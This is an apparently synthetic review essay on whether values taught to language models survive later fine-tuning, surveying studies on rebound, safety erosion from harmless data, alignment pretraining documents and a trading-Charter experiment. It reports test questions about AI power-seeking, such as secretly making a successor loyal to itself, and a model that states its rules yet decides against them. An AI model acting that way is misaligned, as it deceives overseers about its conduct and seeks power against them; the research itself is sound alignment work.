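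Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 1 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 1 billion, and a customer then trains it on another 10 million. Then k is 1,000 and l is 0.01. If the constant is 1 and training on the customer's data raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.0002 bits per token, it raises the loss on the fine-tuning data by about 0.2 bits per token. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, barely stretches.

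The proof treats all text as strings of two symbols, arranged in a branching tree, and assumes that larger models capture more levels of the tree. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities at the ends of the branches follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest. Ji and colleagues say this last assumption is the theory's main limitation.

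Two other problems look more serious. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas a real model is trained on them one after another. Ji and colleagues also read a rising γ as worse compression, but the paper defines γ as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression. The factor k doesn't depend on the sign, but the claim that further training damages the fine-tuned behaviour does, so that claim has to rest on their experiments.

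### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, its quick return to that behaviour after fine-tuning has changed it.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned a model and saved a copy after each third of the data. They trained earlier copies on answers written by later copies, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. When Llama 2 7B had learned from general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.167 for the third copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.235 for the reverse. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The results fit resistance, but a later copy might learn earlier answers more easily because it had already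 passed through that stage of training, whatever the pretraining corpus contained.

The rebound tests used two tasks, writing positive film reviews and answering questions safely. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models that had seen more good examples started better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretraining behaviour.

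Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. A model with 72 billion weights also rebounded. More pretraining had a similar effect in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. The film-review results also held when the second stage used preference training, and when the bad examples came before the good ones.

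In all of these tests, the second stage taught the opposite of the first, so the new examples must account for some of the decline. The effect of longer pretraining could also have another explanation, because *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes of any kind. A version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterward. In much smaller models, adding random noise to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining.

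Random noise contains no information about any value, so a model with long pretraining might lose its fine-tuned behaviour quickly because its weights are fragile, without any pull from the corpus. In their small models, Springer and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did more damage to the ability to predict ordinary web text after longer pretraining, although elasticity should protect that ability. They did not see the decline on standard tests in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may start later in larger models or not at all.

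### Two forces during fine-tuning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the effect of the new examples from the effect of the model's current state. They track the probability that a model's answer meets some standard, such as being safe. In the simplest version of their theory, a small step of fine-tuning changes that probability in proportion to

a(1 − a) · (F_drive + F_rebound)

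F_drive = Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ) pᵢ

F_rebound = −a Σᵢ uᵢ² + (1 − a) Σᵢ vᵢ²

Here a is the current probability of an acceptable answer. Among acceptable answers, uᵢ is the probability that the next token is i, and vᵢ is the same probability among unacceptable answers. pᵢ is the share of new training examples that use token i. The driving force depends on the new examples, while the rebound force depends only on the model.

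Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable and the other 10% are spread evenly over four opening words, so that Σvᵢ² = 0.25. If every acceptable answer opens with the same word, Σuᵢ² = 1 and the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.025 = −0.875. If the acceptable answers are spread evenly over ten opening words, the force is −0.09 + 0.025 = −0.065, less than a thirteenth as strong. If only 10% of answers are acceptable and all of them open with the same word, the force is +0.125, which pushes the model towards the standard.

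This force pushes against the answers the model currently favours, and pushes harder when those answers are all alike. Despite its name, it does not point towards the pretraining corpus, which is not in the formula. In the example, if the new training data matched the model's current answers exactly, the two forces would cancel and the model would not change.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, and safety fell quickly to about its starting level however long the first stage had lasted. Bad behaviour was just as unstable, and models that had learned it from misaligned examples lost most of it after a few steps of training on good ones. Models that had learned safety from a single fixed template lost it faster than models that had seen varied answers. This happened even when the second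 stage contained only harmless general instructions, which is the test closest to ordinary further training.

They then trained the models a third time, on the original data. To make the comparison fair, they started from copies whose scores had fallen back to about their level before any of this training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models recovered. A model can therefore score as though it had never learned a value and still relearn it unusually fast. Relearning tests use that speed to detect suppression.

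When a norm has changed, this effect applies to both the new norm and the old one. If later training weakens the new norm, briefly retraining the model on it should restore it. But if the developer also taught the old norm by fine-tuning, a few old examples may bring that norm back just as quickly. OpenAI's 2024 guidance on users who believe the Earth is flat would be an example of such an old norm, if the company trained models on it. Huang and colleagues could not measure either force directly in a large model. Their theory also covers only fine-tuning on limited data, so its predictions may not hold for the much longer training that companies do.

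### Which harmless examples cause the drift

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. They took a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers and calculated, for each example i, the size of the gradient

Gᵢ = ‖∇_θ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀)‖

which indicates how strongly the example would push on the weights θ₀ of the aligned model. They then fine-tuned copies of two models on 3,000 examples each, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random sample.

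In the table, the safety margin measures how well a model's refusals survive random changes to its weights. The two distances are KL divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Before this fine-tuning, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama.

| Model | Examples used | Safety margin kept | Harmful requests that succeeded | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
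|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 62.2% | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 72.6% | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Near the median | 83.4% | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 72.2% | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 78.0% | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near the median | 87.6% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients moved both models furthest from their aligned behaviour and closest to their pretrained behaviour. Most of these examples were short-answer tasks, such as sorting a text into a category, where the dataset gave a word or two and the aligned model would have written a longer reply. The answers differed in format, not in anything related to safety, but training on them still made the models less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model to fill in forms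 could therefore weaken a value unrelated to the forms.

Over four successive training tasks, leaving such examples out cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.2% for Qwen 2.5, and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1. The selection took 51% more computing. The choice of examples seems to matter beyond the fact that smaller gradients move a model less, because when Bach and colleagues capped the size of the gradients instead, the Qwen figure fell only to 31.2%. Their evidence that the gradients point back towards the pretrained weights is weaker, since the correlations were modest and appeared only in the last layers.

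### Values learned from pretraining documents

The values in these experiments came from fine-tuning or preference training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues changed the pretraining documents instead. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's.

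The researchers tested the models with two-option questions, such as whether an AI designing its successor should secretly make it loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding documents about good behaviour lowered the rate to 9%, filtering the text lowered it to 31%, and adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On a second set of questions, for which nobody had written matching documents, the documents about good behaviour still cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

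These differences shrank but did not disappear after Tice and colleagues turned the models into assistants. When the prompt contained only the question and instructions for answering it, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 35% of the time, and the one trained with good documents chose it 13% of the time.

The researchers then tested elasticity directly by training the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The models stayed close to their levels after assistant training and did not return to their pretraining levels. The assistant training had used about 4 billion tokens, so in Ji and colleagues' notation k was about 138 and l about 0.18. The model that had read about badly behaved AI could have reverted a long way, since its rate had fallen from 51% at the end of pretraining to 27%.

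This is the best evidence against a general pull towards pretraining values, but the test was gentle. The further training included nothing about how an AI should behave and repeated multiple-choice practice the models had already had. Two-option questions may also miss changes that would show up in longer answers. The safety examples in the assistant training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the power-seeking that the questions covered. For the model trained on ordinary text, assistant training had lowered the rate by only about ten points, so there was little for further training to undo.

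Timing also made a difference. Tice and colleagues tried adding the good documents only during midtraining (a shorter stage on selected text at the end of pretraining) or only in a brief stage after midtraining.

| When the good documents appeared | Tokens of good documents | Bad choices before assistant training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
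| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Documents added at the end worked nearly as well as documents spread throughout, and used about a tenth as many tokens. A developer could therefore update a finished base model without repeating pretraining, but would have to redo the assistant training afterwards.

Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and explains why it chose the other, much as an overruling opinion such as *Wayfair* does with an old rule. Adding the good documents worked much better than removing text about AI. But they closely matched the kinds of situations tested, and stories about kindly AI companions had much less effect.

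### Newer values taught with documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, partly because AI developers have given this value little attention. They trained one copy of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%.

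They then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated instructions. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, when the difference was no longer significant. The large early fall shows that unrelated training can weaken a newly taught value. But because both copies had learned to favour animals, their similar final scores show that the documents had lost their advantage, not that the value had gone. The second copy improved during the unrelated training, perhaps because skill at answering questions raises scores on the test. The comparison is also uneven, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million.

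Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because they taught the value to a model that was already an assistant. That may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because in another of their experiments they started from a base model, and ordinary instruction training again greatly reduced its compassion scores.

A larger set of experiments used invented rules, so that nothing in the pretraining corpus could interfere. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose which trading ship to send on a voyage. They first trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-dealing Charter, and another group on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then turned the models into assistants and fine-tuned them on 8,192 decisions in which following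 the Charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship.

When the Charter and profit later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion weights that had been trained on 190 million tokens about the Charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning decisions, or 2%, with decisions in which the dispatcher chose profit over the Charter. With that change, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, even though the documents about the Charter contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the contrary examples. When asked, the model could still state the Charter's rules, and its answers expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before.

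The switch is understandable because the other 98% of the decisions were consistent with either motive, which left profit as the only simple rule that fitted all of the fine-tuning data. Still, the result shows that a large volume of documents gives little protection when later examples contradict them.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would apply rules that it had read about but not practised. They fine-tuned models on decisions that followed the Charter but depended on only five of its seven clauses. The largest model then followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the Charter. A model with 27 billion weights did so 37% of the time, compared with 26% for one that had never read the Charter.

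The effect of the Charter documents also depended on the method of later training. In a separate test on another model, the documents made a difference of 34 percentage points when the model learned to imitate sample decisions, but only 8 points when it was rewarded for correct choices through reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter and then picked the more profitable ship anyway.

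### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the further training contained. The earlier value gave way quickly when Ji and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues in most of their tests, used examples that contradicted it, but not when Tice and colleagues used programming and multiple-choice questions. Bach and colleagues found a middle case, in which harmless examples did damage when their format clashed with the model's usual answers. Their results also suggest why two sets of unrelated data can have different effects, since terse answers may disturb a model more than tasks it has already practiced.

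Model size explains much less. Ji and colleagues found that rebound grew with size, but they saw it clearly at 7 billion weights, the same size at which Tice and colleagues saw none. The 110-billion-weight model in the Charter experiments also abandoned a rule after 164 examples, even though pretraining had never taught it to maximise profit for trading ships.

The choice of measure could hide a change. After the contrary examples, the Charter model stated the same principles but made different decisions, so asking only about its principles would have missed the change. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions put to an AI assistant, which fall somewhere between asking about principles and watching decisions. The models that seemed stable in their tests might have looked less stable in a realistic task.

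The opposing papers agree more than their titles suggest about how a value's persistence depends on the stage at which the model learned it. Both predict that values present in the pretraining corpus will last, and the effects of the extra documents did persist through assistant training. There is much less support for the stronger claim that any further training moves a model back toward the corpus's values. On this evidence, an old value is most likely to return when the new data contains examples of it, and harmless data brings it back only under some conditions. None of the researchers tested a norm that a court or a developer had replaced, so applying these findings to superseded norms takes some guesswork.

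### Keeping a revised norm in force

Suppose a developer has trained a model to apply *Wayfair*, and an accounting firm fine-tunes it on old invoices. An invoice for a customer in a state where the seller had a shop fits both *Quill* and *Wayfair*, because the seller owed the tax under either rule. An invoice from 2015 that charges no tax because the seller had no shop or warehouse in the state fits only *Quill*. In the Charter experiment, contrary examples making up 2% of the data reversed a model's behaviour. The firm should therefore look for invoices that fit only *Quill* before training, and either leave them out or state their dates prominently and add recent invoices that charge the tax. Nobody has tested whether the dates alone would be enough.

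The same applies to developers who reuse training data. A collection of model answers from 2024 may include some that follow guidance the company has since withdrawn, and a few hundred of these could outweigh a large body of documents about the new guidance. After revising a norm, a developer needs to search its later datasets for examples of the old one and, in reinforcement learning, check that the scoring doesn't reward the old behaviour.

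Every later training stage should include examples in which the new rule is applied and the old rule would give a different answer, because models often failed to apply clauses that they had only read about. The examples should also vary in wording and setting, since models lost safe behaviour faster when they had learned it from a fixed template. *Value Drifts* found that fine-tuning can shift a model's stance early, so the developer should test whether the model follows the new norm during each stage as well as at the end.

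A few hundred examples can't cover a norm that affects many kinds of writing, such as an attitude to interracial marriage or a general principle about honesty. To change such a norm, a developer could add documents late in pretraining that explain the change and show people applying the new norm in many situations, much like Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents. Assistant training should come afterwards, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw much of the benefit disappear when they added documents to a finished assistant and then kept training it.

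A developer could collect a year's overrulings and policy changes and add them all to the next base model, rather than repeat the assistant training for each ruling. Until then, it could rely on search and a small set of examples, but it would have to include those examples again each time it trained the current model.
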